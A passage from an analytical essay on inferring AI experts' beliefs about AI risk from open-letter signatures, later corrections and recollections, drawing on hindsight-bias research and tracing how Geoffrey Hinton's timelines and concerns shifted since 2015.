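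Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not believe the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

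They signed anyway because they wanted somebody to pay attention. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that you never agree with everything in such a document, so "you weigh it up".

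Some of their worries fit our three beliefs. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), was worried about alignment. James Koppel, who studies programming tools, feared extinction and argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build powerful AI. Others talked about misuse. Vardi expected better phishing emails, and Rosman worried about scammers who fake a kidnapping by cloning the supposed victim's voice and about people using language models to make poisons.

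Many of the other worries don't fit any of the three. Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs. Some worried about people's attachment to chatbots, the power of a few large companies, or the low pay of the workers who label training data. Winfield also complained about wasted energy, saying that the Go-playing program AlphaGo needed 50 kilowatts for a game that a human can play on the energy from an egg sandwich.

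Every signer the students heard from thought AI development was moving too fast. We can't infer their timelines from this, because a person can think that companies release chatbots too hastily and still not expect human-level AI before 2090.

One item on the students' questionnaire comes close to our question. Signers rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that "unintentionally misaligned AI is a greater concern than maliciously applied AI". They were comparing two worries at a single date, so their answers don't show whether either worry had changed. A signer might have strongly agreed because she had just decided that alignment was very hard, or because she had never worried much about criminals using AI. The students also asked whether artificial general intelligence was likely "within a lifetime". Ana could have agreed with that both before and after she moved her forecast from 2060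 to 2035.

The study has obvious weaknesses. It is a student paper, and only about a quarter of the people contacted took part. Signers with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves than signers who agreed with the letter. Most of the interviews took place a month or more after the letter came out, when it had attracted a lot of criticism, and some signers may have wanted to distance themselves from it. All the interviewees approved the way the paper presents them, which makes misquotation unlikely but also gave them a chance to soften what they had said.

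For these reasons, we can't conclude that most of the 27,565 people who had signed by 5 May rejected the apocalyptic scenario. But a few signers who disagreed are enough to show that a signature doesn't imply agreement, and the study includes several.

### What we can infer from a signature

A signature shows that the signer agreed with the text on balance, or wanted the publicity enough to sign anyway. It doesn't show that the signer held any particular one of the three beliefs, or when their views changed.

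Suppose the Future of Life Institute invites Ana to sign, and we know nothing about her views. We think it equally likely that she is worried mainly about loss of control, that she is worried mainly about misuse, and that she isn't worried. Say that people in these groups would sign 40%, 35% and 5% of the time. If she signs, the probabilities go from a third each to 50%, 44% and 6%. We can be fairly sure that she is worried, but we have learned very little about what worries her. (The numbers are invented, but the two groups of worried people would have to behave very differently to change this.)

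The date of a signature mostly reflects when someone wrote a letter and asked for signatures. It doesn't show when the signer became worried, because someone who has been worried for ten years is about as likely to sign as someone who became worried that week. For example, the pause letter's footnotes cite Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Both men signed in 2023, years after publishing these books on AI and its risks.

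In our coding table, a signature alone is therefore no better than grade 4, emphasis. It can get a higher grade only if the signer explains it. People who helped with the wording are a partial exception. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff consulted Bengio, Russell and the heads of several organizations when writing the letter, and the other signers first heard of it when someone asked them to sign. The text is probably closer to Bengio's views than to those of, for example, Gary Marcus, another AI researcher who signed, but Bengio's own account of his reasons is still better evidence.

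Some people listed or reported as signers did not sign, so signatures are also worth checking. The institute admitted that someone had maliciously added false names to the pause letter's early list. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* wrongly reported that LeCun had signed the letter, which he publicly opposed. The Center for AI Safety did confirm each signature on the extinction statement, by email or personal contact.

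Signers of a later statement also had mixed motives. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause". The AI researcher David Krueger guessed that many of them had "a general sense of uneasiness" that came from many causes. Both men were describing other people's motives, so this is weaker evidence than the students' interviews, but it supports the same conclusion.

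### Is a shorter statement better evidence?

One could object that these problems come from the pause letter's length. Vardi could reject nearly every line and still find something to support. The extinction statement has no proposals for watermarks or regulators that might have been someone's reason for signing, so on this view, anyone who signed it must have believed that AI might cause human extinction.

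Someone can sign a statement about the risk of extinction from AI without believing that AI poses that risk. The computer security expert Bruce Schneier signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as a comparison. He thought AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear weapons as a risk worth taking seriously without panic, and that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

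In his post, Schneier supported his present view by quoting a passage from his 2018 book, where he said he was "less worried about AI" than about the older technologies it builds on. This suggests that at least one signer of the 2023 statement was about as worried as he had been five years earlier.

He was one of more than 350 signers, and most of the others presumably did mean "extinction". So the objection is partly right. A signature on the short statement is better evidence than one on the pause letter that someone took extinction seriously, but it is worse evidence of why. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that Hendrycks kept the text short to unite experts who might disagree about specific risks or how to prevent them. The organizers therefore left out the details that would have shown which beliefs the signers held.

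The statement doesn't give a timeline, either. Three of its critics thought most signers believed runaway AI was still some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody can yet foresee, and Schneier agreed with them. The critics were guessing, but nothing in the statement contradicts them. Signing also doesn't show when signers' views changed, since Hendrycks told Roose the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private.

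### People who didn't sign

If Ana in our example had declined the invitation to sign, the probabilities would have moved from a third each to 27% for loss of control, 30% for misuse and 43% for no worry. Most people don't sign most letters, so a missing signature is weak evidence even that someone isn't worried.

Hinton did not sign the pause letter, and he has given several reasons. He told The New York Times (2023) that he hadn't wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit his job. Smithsonian Magazine reported that he told CNN the United States shouldn't stop when countries such as China would carry on. In a Reuters interview carried by Insurance Journal (2023), he called a pause "utterly unrealistic". The New York Times also mentioned that he hadn't signed a second letter that spring, but that letter came from 19 current and former leaders of an academic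 society, so he may never have had the chance.

On 5 May 2023, Hinton tweeted that AI had "so much possible benefit" that people should keep developing it and put comparable resources into making it safe (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). The following February, someone at an event in Toronto asked him whether AI was moving too fast. He said it was, but that slowing down wouldn't solve the problem, and that this was the key reason he hadn't signed the letter (IT World Canada, *The world according to Hinton*). *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (The Logic, 2024) reported from the same event that he thought the economic incentives were now too strong.

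The first of these reasons is about his job, and the rest are about the remedy. The first suggests that he might have signed if he had been free to, but the others suggest that he wouldn't have. We can't tell which mattered most to him in March, but none of them implies that he thought the danger was small. In the Reuters interview he also said that he considered AI an existential risk, close enough that "we ought to be working very hard right now".

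Vardi, by contrast, signed the pause letter and told the students that "doomsday is not upon us". Judging by signatures alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that he feared extinction more than Hinton did. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive whom the students interviewed, agreed with Hinton that there would be no pause, but he signed because he thought it was the only way to get so much attention.

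At the end of May, Hinton signed the extinction statement. His signature doesn't show that he had become more worried since March, because he had left Google in the meantime and the new text didn't ask for a pause. Altman also signed, as did many other leading figures who had not signed the March letter, according to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023). The new statement required nothing specific of anyone, whereas the March letter would have required Altman's company to stop training its next model.

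In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed another Future of Life Institute text, the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described it as a call to suspend work on artificial general intelligence, which would be a wider ban. For Hinton this looks like a change of mind about remedies, although he could have opposed a six-month pause and favoured a ban on superintelligence all along. He may have come to think that a halt was more feasible, or that it was worth demanding even if it wasn't. Shorter timelines or a gloomier view of alignment could have led him to sign, but we can't tell from the signature which, if either, did.

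People sometimes decline to sign a statement because they reject its central claim. A week after the extinction statement came out, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a letter to his newsletter's readers, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, in which he said that he respected many of the signers but couldn't see how AI would cause extinction. Without that letter, we couldn't tell from his missing name whether he disagreed with the statement or agreed with it but had been away.

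## How far can later clarifications and recollections be trusted?

Ng explained within a week why he hadn't signed, and Schneier explained within two days why he had. Other experts have commented on their earlier views months or years later, when their memories and opinions may have changed.

Suppose a newspaper reported in June 2023 that Ana was "terrified" of AI. A later statement from her could correct the report, explain what she meant, recall what she used to believe, or announce a new change of mind.

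| Kind of statement | What Ana says later | What it can show about 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "I said 'worried', not 'terrified'." | Which words she used, if someone kept a recording |
| Explanation | "I was talking about swindlers." | What she probably meant, if it fits her other statements from that time |
| Recollection | "Until that spring I would have said 2060." | Roughly what she believed before, and in which direction she moved |
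| New change of mind | "I now think alignment is easier than we feared." | Almost nothing |

A single sentence can contain both a recollection of an old belief and a statement of a new one. For example, Ana might say in 2026 that she used to think alignment was hopeless and now thinks it is manageable.

### Two corrections

On 31 May 2023, the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio "feels 'lost' over life's work". In his August essay, Bengio denied ever having said this to anyone. He wrote that he had told the interviewer "It is challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside", especially for someone who had built his career and identity around doing something useful for society.

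The BBC put "lost" in quotation marks, so either the BBC or Bengio was wrong about his words. Bengio quoted himself at length and was probably working from a text, but he wrote the denial more than ten weeks after the headline, and only the full recording could settle it. Whether he felt lost or emotionally challenged matters little here, because he doesn't mention timelines, alignment or misuse in either version. The correction means only that we shouldn't treat the word "lost" as evidence of a strong belief.

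Hinton corrected The New York Times on the day it published his interview. He began his tweet about leaving to talk about the dangers of AI by complaining that the article "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google", and ended it by saying that Google "has acted very responsibly". Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reprints the whole tweet. DW and CNN also included the correction in their stories about his resignation.

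Unlike Bengio, Hinton wasn't disputing a quotation. He was disputing a motive, which no recording can show. We have some reason to believe him, because he had already called Google a "proper steward" in the interview itself, and he told the BBC that he had "some good things" to say about the company, as TechPowerUp reported. (People who have just left a job also have reasons to be polite about their old employer.)

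Hinton's reason for resigning isn't one of our three beliefs, but his tweet about it is modest evidence that the interview quoted him accurately on timelines. He was annoyed enough by one implication to correct it in public within hours. If the newspaper had also misquoted him on how soon AI might become smarter than people, he would probably have mentioned that too.

A later statement that looks like a correction sometimes comes from someone other than the expert. Fortune (2023) reported in May that Hinton regretted his life's work. Later that year Joshua Rothman, who had profiled Hinton for The New Yorker, said in a radio interview that Hinton "doesn't regret what he did" (transcript in WNYC Studios, *Geoffrey Hinton*). Both are journalists' summaries, and either could fairly describe what Hinton told The New York Times, which was that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody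 else would have done the work if he hadn't.

### Explaining what you meant

Right after his denial, Bengio explained what he had meant. He said he had been changing his mind about whether his research, which aimed to close the gap between AI and human intelligence, fit his values. He had begun to ask whether such work was good or dangerous for humanity, given how society is organized and that people can use powerful tools for good or bad.

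That is much more than he told the BBC in the sentence he quoted. The remark about good and bad uses sounds like a worry about misuse, which nobody could have found in the original. An explanation can therefore include a belief that the speaker formed, or only put into words, after the interview. It is safest to date the belief to the explanation, and to the interview only if other evidence from that time supports it. Bengio's essay about the "genocidal human" supports the earlier date here, because he published it nine days before the BBC headline.

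A later explanation also has to be about the statement we want to understand. In a report from late 2025 or after, Arise TV quotes Hinton as saying there is "a big distinction between two different kinds of risk". One is bad actors misusing AI, which he said is already happening, and the other is AI becoming a bad actor. We can't use this distinction to decide which risk he had in mind when he talked about Putin's robots in May 2023. The later quote isn't about the robots, which combine the two risks, and it doesn't show how clearly he was separating them at the time. Schneier's blog post is far more useful because he named the statement he had signed and the word he should have read more carefully.

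Experts sometimes give different explanations at different times, as Hinton did about the pause letter, but this isn't a sign of dishonesty. *Thinking About Thinking* (2026) discusses a study of 89 legal decisions by adjudicators who had to judge whether claimants were lying. One of the adjudicators' most common and influential assumptions was that people understand their own mental processes and can explain them. They counted it against claimants if the claimants couldn't say why they had left something out earlier or gave varying accounts of their own thinking, although honest people do this too.

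### Remembering an old belief

Most of the evidence presented so far about experts' views before 2023 comes from their own recollections. Psychologists can test how accurate such recollections are by asking people a question and later asking them what they answered.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974; published in a journal in 1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, did this with President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Israeli students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as whether Nixon would meet Mao at least once. Two weeks to several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their figures or, if they had forgotten, to work out what they would have said. The students then marked which outcomes they thought had happened.

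About three quarters of the students showed hindsight bias, tending to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to things they believed had happened. Based on Fischhoff and Beyth's fitted trend lines, a student who had given an outcome 20% would typically remember about 61% if she thought it had happened, and about 20% if she thought it hadn't. (The 61% is rough, because few unlikely outcomes came true.) Only 57% of the students tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they really had to events they thought hadn't happened, and this effect was weak.

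Students also forgot how often they had been surprised. As far as they knew, one in ten of the outcomes they had called impossible had happened, but almost none of the outcomes they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had.

Later attempts to reproduce hindsight bias have had mixed results. In a related experiment published in 1975, Fischhoff told people how an event had turned out and asked them to estimate its odds as if they didn't know. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2021, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful one had 890 participants and found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The same team also reproduced a 1977 experiment on how people judge scientific results they have already heard, with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's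 *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. None of these replications repeated the Nixon study's test of memory, so even the successful ones support it only indirectly.

The Nixon students knew how the trips had turned out, but nobody in 2023 knew when human-level AI would arrive. A study of people who changed their minds after reading an argument is closer to our problem. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) asked American students at the start of a semester whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They picked 128 with strong views on either side and brought them in 7 to 11 weeks later to read a one-sided article. The students then stated their current belief, handed in the sheet, and tried to recall their original answer.

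On a nine-point scale where 1 is the most extreme version of the student's own opinion, students who read an article against their view moved from an average of 2.23 to 4.02. Afterward, they recalled having started at 3.58, so they remembered a shift of only 0.44 points, about a quarter of the actual 1.79. A second experiment with 117 students gave almost the same fraction.

Some of this is probably ordinary drift towards the middle, because the researchers had chosen people with extreme answers. Even students who had read an article supporting their views recalled their old views as milder than they were, by 0.42 points. But the drift was about three times as large for students who had read an opposing article.

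If Ana's memory were equally poor, then after moving her date for human-level AI from 2060 to 2035, she would recall her earlier date as about 2041. She might sincerely tell a reporter that her view had hardly changed. Experts should do better. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as their topic partly because students know little about the research and aren't very committed to their opinions, while a scientist who has spent forty years on neural networks has more to remember. Still, the students who understood and remembered the article best were no better at recalling their old beliefs, so being clever may not help much.

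People will even accept someone else's version of what they used to think. In an unfinished experiment on gun control, Wolfe and Williams (2020) showed some participants the opposite of their original answer and asked them to confirm it, and 80% accepted it as their own. So if an interviewer begins a question with "You used to think this was fifty years away" and the expert agrees, that may be very weak evidence that the expert once thought so.

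### Which way a recollection bends

Recollections of the form "I used to think it was far off" can be wrong in two directions.

Hindsight bias makes people remember their old view as closer to their new one than it was. By the spring of 2023, a chatbot had passed a bar exam, and an expert who had thought this very unlikely might remember having half expected it. People make the same error when they reconstruct an old belief from their present one, as the students in the spanking study did. In both cases, the date an expert remembers predicting moves closer to the date they predict now, so the real update was larger than the one they report. Some experts who changed their minds won't report any change, so searching for the phrase "I used to think" will miss them.

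Under a theory that the psychologist Michael Ross published in 1989, people can also make the opposite error and remember too much change. As Wolfe and Williams describe it, people start from what they think now and then ask themselves whether they are likely to have changed. Someone who assumes that her opinions are stable will remember an old opinion that resembles her present one, but someone who believes she has changed may exaggerate the difference. For example, a man who has just paid for a memory course may recall having been more forgetful than he was. An expert whom newspapers have described as a convert has a strong reason to assume that he changed, and might remember the date he used to predict as later each time he retells the story.

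Hinton's recollections could show this second error. As we saw, he recalled a longer earlier estimate in May 2023 than he had in March, so his remembered view moved away from his present one in about six weeks. But he may have been answering a different question, and two remarks are too few to decide. A remark from before 2023 is a better check, and we discuss one from 2015 below.

Public identity may also distort recollections. *Learning from the past* reports a study that asked Germans about the pandemic in 2020 and asked them at the end of 2022 to recall their answers. Vaccinated people tended to remember seeing more risk than they had reported, and unvaccinated people tended to remember seeing less. The distortion was especially strong in people who saw their vaccination status as an important part of who they were. If AI researchers are similar, those known for warning about AI will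 remember having worried earlier than they did, and well-known sceptics will remember having worried less. The two camps would then seem to have been further apart in 2020 than they were.

These errors can easily distort the remembered size of an update, but they are less likely to reverse its direction. On average, even the students in the spanking study correctly remembered which way their views had moved. So when an expert says that AI used to seem far off to her, it is reasonable to believe that her timelines got shorter but to doubt any number of years she gives.

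We also need to know which period a recollection refers to. In April 2025, Hinton told CBS that AI had developed even faster than he had originally expected, according to Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. "Originally" could mean before 2023, which would make this another account of the change we are studying, or in 2023, which would mean he has since shortened his timelines again. Without knowing which, we can't use the remark as evidence of what he believed before 2023.

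### Changes of mind since 2023

The easiest mistake with a later statement is to use a new opinion to interpret an old one. Hinton has given several interviews that could lead readers to do this.

In June 2026 he told NBC News that he used to think "we should try very hard to prevent lethal autonomous weapons", but that the war in Ukraine had made the question much more complicated. Business Insider's *‘Godfather of AI’ Says War in Ukraine Changed His View* (2026) quotes him as saying that Ukraine "is surviving because of drones" and that it is very hard to argue that one country should refuse to use them. He was still uneasy, and called AI's role in modern warfare "a mess". (The article points out that people still pilot most of Ukraine's drones, so they are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons than he suggests.)

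In October 2023, twenty months into the full-scale war, Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton had used an interview with 60 Minutes to call on governments to commit to not building battlefield robots. His more tolerant view came later. Someone who knew only the interview where he expressed it might wrongly conclude from the remark about Putin's robots that he had never objected to military robots in general, only to Putin's. The later view is about what countries should do, and it doesn't show that he now thinks AI is harder to misuse.

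New opinions also get exaggerated. *Geoffrey Hinton changes stance on military AI due to Ukraine war*, a summary on an aggregator site, quotes Hinton as saying of using AI in warfare that "now I think we have to". Business Insider's report does not contain that sentence, and in it he says only that he is less sure than he was.

Since 2025 he has also argued for building AI that cares about people. In August 2025 he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" (Fortune, 2025). At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he compared a very capable AI to a parent looking after a child, and told The Telegraph that if we don't make such systems care about us, "we're toast". EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he questioned whether this caring would last in a system that can rewrite its own code. According to ZN.UA's Ukrainian-language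 article *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює, треба, щоб ШІ «любив нас більше за себе»*, he also thinks that an emergency off switch won't work in the long run and that AI has to love us more than itself.

It's unclear whether he now considers alignment easier or harder. He seems to like one proposal but doubts that it would last, and he has given up on a simpler remedy. In 2023 he treated control as an open question, saying that companies shouldn't scale up their systems until they understood whether they could control them. If we read his later views back into that year, we might conclude that he had already given up on controlling AI.

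The Ukrainian article also reports that Hinton called for slowing the development of superintelligence. The key reason he gave in February 2024 for not signing the 2023 pause letter was that slowing down wouldn't solve the problem. A reader who knew only what the article reports would probably guess that he hadn't signed entirely for Google's sake.

In November 2026, *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (Αρσενίου, 2026) reported Hinton's warning that humanity might have been better off if nobody had ever developed AI. This doesn't prove that Fortune was right about his regret in May 2023, because it came three and a half years later and wishing that nobody had invented something isn't the same as blaming yourself for your part in it. Nor does it mean that he wants to get rid of AI. In Tenerife, a couple of weeks before the Greek report, he had argued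 that its potential benefits were too great to simply abandon it.

Bengio's later work raises the same problem. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, so he presumably thinks a safe design is possible. But this doesn't show that he was hopeful about it in 2023, when he wrote in the August essay that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". It also doesn't show that he has since changed his mind about that sentence, because LawZero's system isn't supposed to be an agent.

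Even an exact quotation can mislead if it is separated from its date. Hinton said in Tenerife in 2026 that AI could plausibly exceed people at almost all intellectual tasks within the next decade, which means by 2036. If someone quoted this without its date alongside his 2023 interviews, it would seem to mean by 2033.

### Weighing a later account

How much we should trust a later account depends mostly on how long the speaker waited to give it, whether an earlier record agrees with it, and whether the speaker gains by telling it.

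Recollections get worse with time. When students in the Nixon study tried to remember their estimates after two weeks, 67% showed hindsight bias about events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did, though the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. We should measure the delay from when the person held the belief, not from the interview that made it famous. When Hinton spoke to CBS in March 2023, he was recalling a view he said he had held until quite recently. If he described today what he thought in 2022, he would be recalling a view from four years ago, after everything that has happened in AI since. If two recollections disagree, the earlier one is usually more reliable.

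Even if a recollection comes after a long delay, an older record can make up for that, so a matching record raises it from grade 2 to grade 1 in our coding table. If the two conflict, we rely on the record for what the person said, as long as both are about the same proposition.

A recollection is weaker evidence if the speaker would gain from it even if it were false. Suppose Ana says that she saw the danger coming years ago. This is flattering, so people may say it whether or not it is true. If the chance that she would say it is 0.6 when it is true and 0.4 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Fewer people volunteer that they dismissed the danger for years and were wrong, but very few would invent it. If the chances are 0.3 and 0.03, the ratio is 10. (Again, the numbers are invented.) By this test, Bengio's admission that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore harmful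 uses of his research deserves more trust than a claim of foresight would. But admitting a mistake can also bring rewards, because a convert makes a better story than someone who has been worried all along, and may persuade more people.

Hinton's recollection of his old view on autonomous weapons does well on two of the three tests. He was looking back several years, but the October 2023 report confirms what he remembered, and he had little to gain from admitting that he had become less certain. We can record the shift as a grade 1 change of mind in a column for remedies, dated between October 2023 and June 2026.

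## What changed in Geoffrey Hinton's assessment?

Most of what we know about Hinton's earlier views comes from what he recalled in 2023. The best exception is a 2015 conversation in which he touched on all three beliefs we examine within a few minutes.

### The conversation at the Royal Society

*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) profiled Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had argued in *Superintelligence* that advanced AI could cause human extinction. At a meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London, Hinton, the keynote speaker, told Bostrom that he didn't expect anyone to achieve AI for decades. "No sooner than 2070," he said, and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless."

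Bostrom asked whether Hinton meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton replied that political systems would use it "to terrorize people", and he believed agencies like the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

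Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that was like asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but less intelligent things don't have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

The date of 2070, the earliest Hinton would accept, belongs under timelines. It was late by the standards of his field. In a poll Bostrom had run, the median AI researcher gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The remark about terror belongs under misuse, because a government chooses the harm. The remark about parents and children is about loss of control, because nobody in it intends harm.

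"Hopeless" is harder to interpret. Hinton said it right after mentioning 2070, so he may have meant that he had no hope of seeing AI soon. Bostrom took it as a remark about whether AI would do good, and Hinton went along with that. But earlier at the meeting, when an attendee objected that people can't even control computer worms, Bostrom had complained that researchers fall into two camps, those who think the problem "is probably hopeless" and those who expect it to solve itself. If Hinton was alluding to that exchange, he was siding with the people who thought nobody could control AI. We should record his meaning as unclear.

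This was small talk at the end of a conference, written down by one reporter, so we shouldn't rely too heavily on the exact wording. But we know what question prompted each of Hinton's answers, and in 2015 he wasn't yet explaining a change of mind.

### From 2070 to the 2030s

In the spring of 2023 Hinton described his old and new timelines to several journalists. The table converts his answers into calendar years, counting from 2023.

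| Interview | Old view | New view |
|---|---|---|
| CBS, March 2023 | 20 to 50 years (2043 to 2073) | 20 years or less (by 2043) |
| The New York Times, May 2023 | 30 to 50 years or even longer (2053 to 2073 or later) | "Obviously, I no longer think that" |
| Wired, May 2023 | 30 to 50 years (2053 to 2073) | 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043) |

The figures in Wired's *What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer* (2023) are the most useful because Hinton gave his old and new views together. His new range ends in 2043, 27 years before the earliest date he would accept in 2015. Since the two don't overlap, we can be confident that his timelines got shorter, even if he was speaking loosely both times.

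The two statements are about slightly different things. In 2015 he was talking about when someone would "achieve" AI, and in 2023 about when it would become smarter than people. The comparison still holds, because anyone who thinks AI won't match people before 2070 must also think it won't surpass them before then. If the difference matters, it makes the update look smaller than it was.

Earlier we wondered whether Hinton had begun to exaggerate how much he had changed his mind, because the old estimate he recalled in May was longer than the one he recalled in March. If he were exaggerating, we would expect him to recall later dates than he really gave. Instead, the dates he recalled begin in 2043 (March) and 2053 (May), 27 and 17 years before the 2070 limit he gave in 2015. The May version is closer to that limit, so his account was becoming more accurate, or at least no less accurate.

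He may have remembered his old view as milder than it was, as most of the students in the Nixon study did. Or he may have moved his date forward between 2015 and 2022, while neural networks were improving quickly, and then remembered his 2022 view correctly. He told CBS that he had held the old view "until quite recently", which fits the second explanation. A dated forecast from around 2020 would show which explanation is right. Without one, we know that his view changed a lot and in which direction, but not how much of the change happened in 2023.

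Two journalists' summaries of Hinton's earlier views also fit the 2015 remark. *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"* (Goodyear) reports that Hinton once thought AI wouldn't surpass human intelligence within our lifetimes. (Hinton, born in December 1947, would have been 122 for most of 2070.) *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports that for decades Hinton saw himself as part of a project that might come to fruition a century later.

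Hinton's new estimate is very uncertain. He told Lazarus "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". In the Amanpour and Company interview (PBS, 2023), he compared predicting the future to looking into fog, where you see clearly for a hundred yards and then hit a kind of wall. He put that wall at about five years, which is where his range for superhuman AI begins. He was no longer confident that superhuman AI was far away, which was reason enough to worry even without being confident that it would overtake us by 2043.

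### A joke, and the date of the change

Hinton's own test for whether AI understood anything was whether it could explain why a joke is funny. He told Wired he had said for years that this would take a long time. Then he made up a joke and gave it to PaLM, Google's large language model, which explained it correctly.

This is good evidence of an update, because he had made a prediction and it failed. A joke usually depends on something the teller leaves unsaid, so a system that only repeated familiar phrases should have trouble with a new one. If that ability came decades early, others might too. The joke is therefore a reason to shorten one's timelines. It tells us very little about whether an AI will do what its makers intend. (If anything, a system that gets a joke should be better at working out what people mean, which might make alignment slightly easier.)

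The timing is less clear. Wired dated the joke to "a few months ago". In the PBS transcript, published a day later, he said "a year or two ago". The New York Times (2023) reported that his view of language models had changed in 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained them on much more data. TIME described a "slow eureka moment" in February 2023, when he realized that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain. These accounts are reasonably consistent if PaLM unsettled him in 2022 and he had the second realization in early 2023.

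Hinton doesn't think people remember such details well. He told Rothman about John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, who described the Watergate conversations before he knew that tapes of them existed. Dean mixed up who had said what, but Hinton thought "the gist of it was all right". It seems fair to treat Hinton's account of his own change of mind the same way, trusting that a joke impressed him but not using the account to date the change to a particular month.

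### Why digital intelligence might be better than the brain

For almost his whole career, Hinton thought the way to improve AI was to make it more like the brain. TechRadar's *5 Ways the 'Godfather of AI' thinks AI could ruin everything* reprints a 2014 remark that he got very excited about discovering a way to improve neural networks when it was also "closely related to how the brain works". He told Lazarus that for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on the subject, he believed brains were better than the machines. He gave up that belief in early 2023, for reasons he explained in several interviews.

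The argument starts from the fact that a neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. In a digital computer, the weights are numbers in a file, and anyone who copies the file to a second computer gets a second network that behaves exactly like the first. In a brain, the connection strengths are physical features of particular cells. No two brains have the same wiring, so a complete list of the connection strengths in Hinton's head would be useless to anyone else.

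Because digital copies are identical, they can share what they learn. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a network and gives each one a different book. Each copy works out how its weights should change in light of its book. The company then averages the changes and applies the result to every copy, so that each has learned something from all 10,000 books. A person who read one book a week would need 192 years to get through them. (The comparison is generous to the machines, because some of what each copy learns can get lost in the averaging.)

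People have to share knowledge through language. Hinton told PBS that we can pass on hundreds of bits of information per second in sentences, while copies of a network can exchange trillions. He told Brown that if he learned a lot about quantum mechanics, getting someone else to understand it would be "a long, painful process". He asked Lazarus to imagine a doctor who had seen 100 million patients, including dozens with your rare disease.

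Sharing explains how a network can take in so much data. Hinton also thought that networks made better use of their connections. He estimated that the models behind chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain, yet held thousands of times as much general knowledge as any person. If that is right, each connection in the model holds at least 100,000 times as much general knowledge as a connection in the brain. He concluded that such models probably have a better way to learn than we do. They use backpropagation, which works backwards from the network's error to find how much each connection contributed to it, then adjusts every connection slightly.

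Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* traces Hinton's change of mind to his own research on making AI use less energy. During his last years at Google, he wanted to build chips that would store the weights in the hardware itself, as the brain does, and run on thirty watts instead of the megawatt today's systems need. Nobody could copy such a network, so each one would have to learn for itself. "They would have to go to school," he told Rothman. He called the idea "mortal computing" because each machine's knowledge would die with it.

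Such machines needed a learning method closer to the brain's than backpropagation is. Hinton said in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* that the methods he invented worked in small networks, but digital systems always did better at larger sizes. He had assumed that his methods were at fault, but then it struck him that digital systems might just be better.

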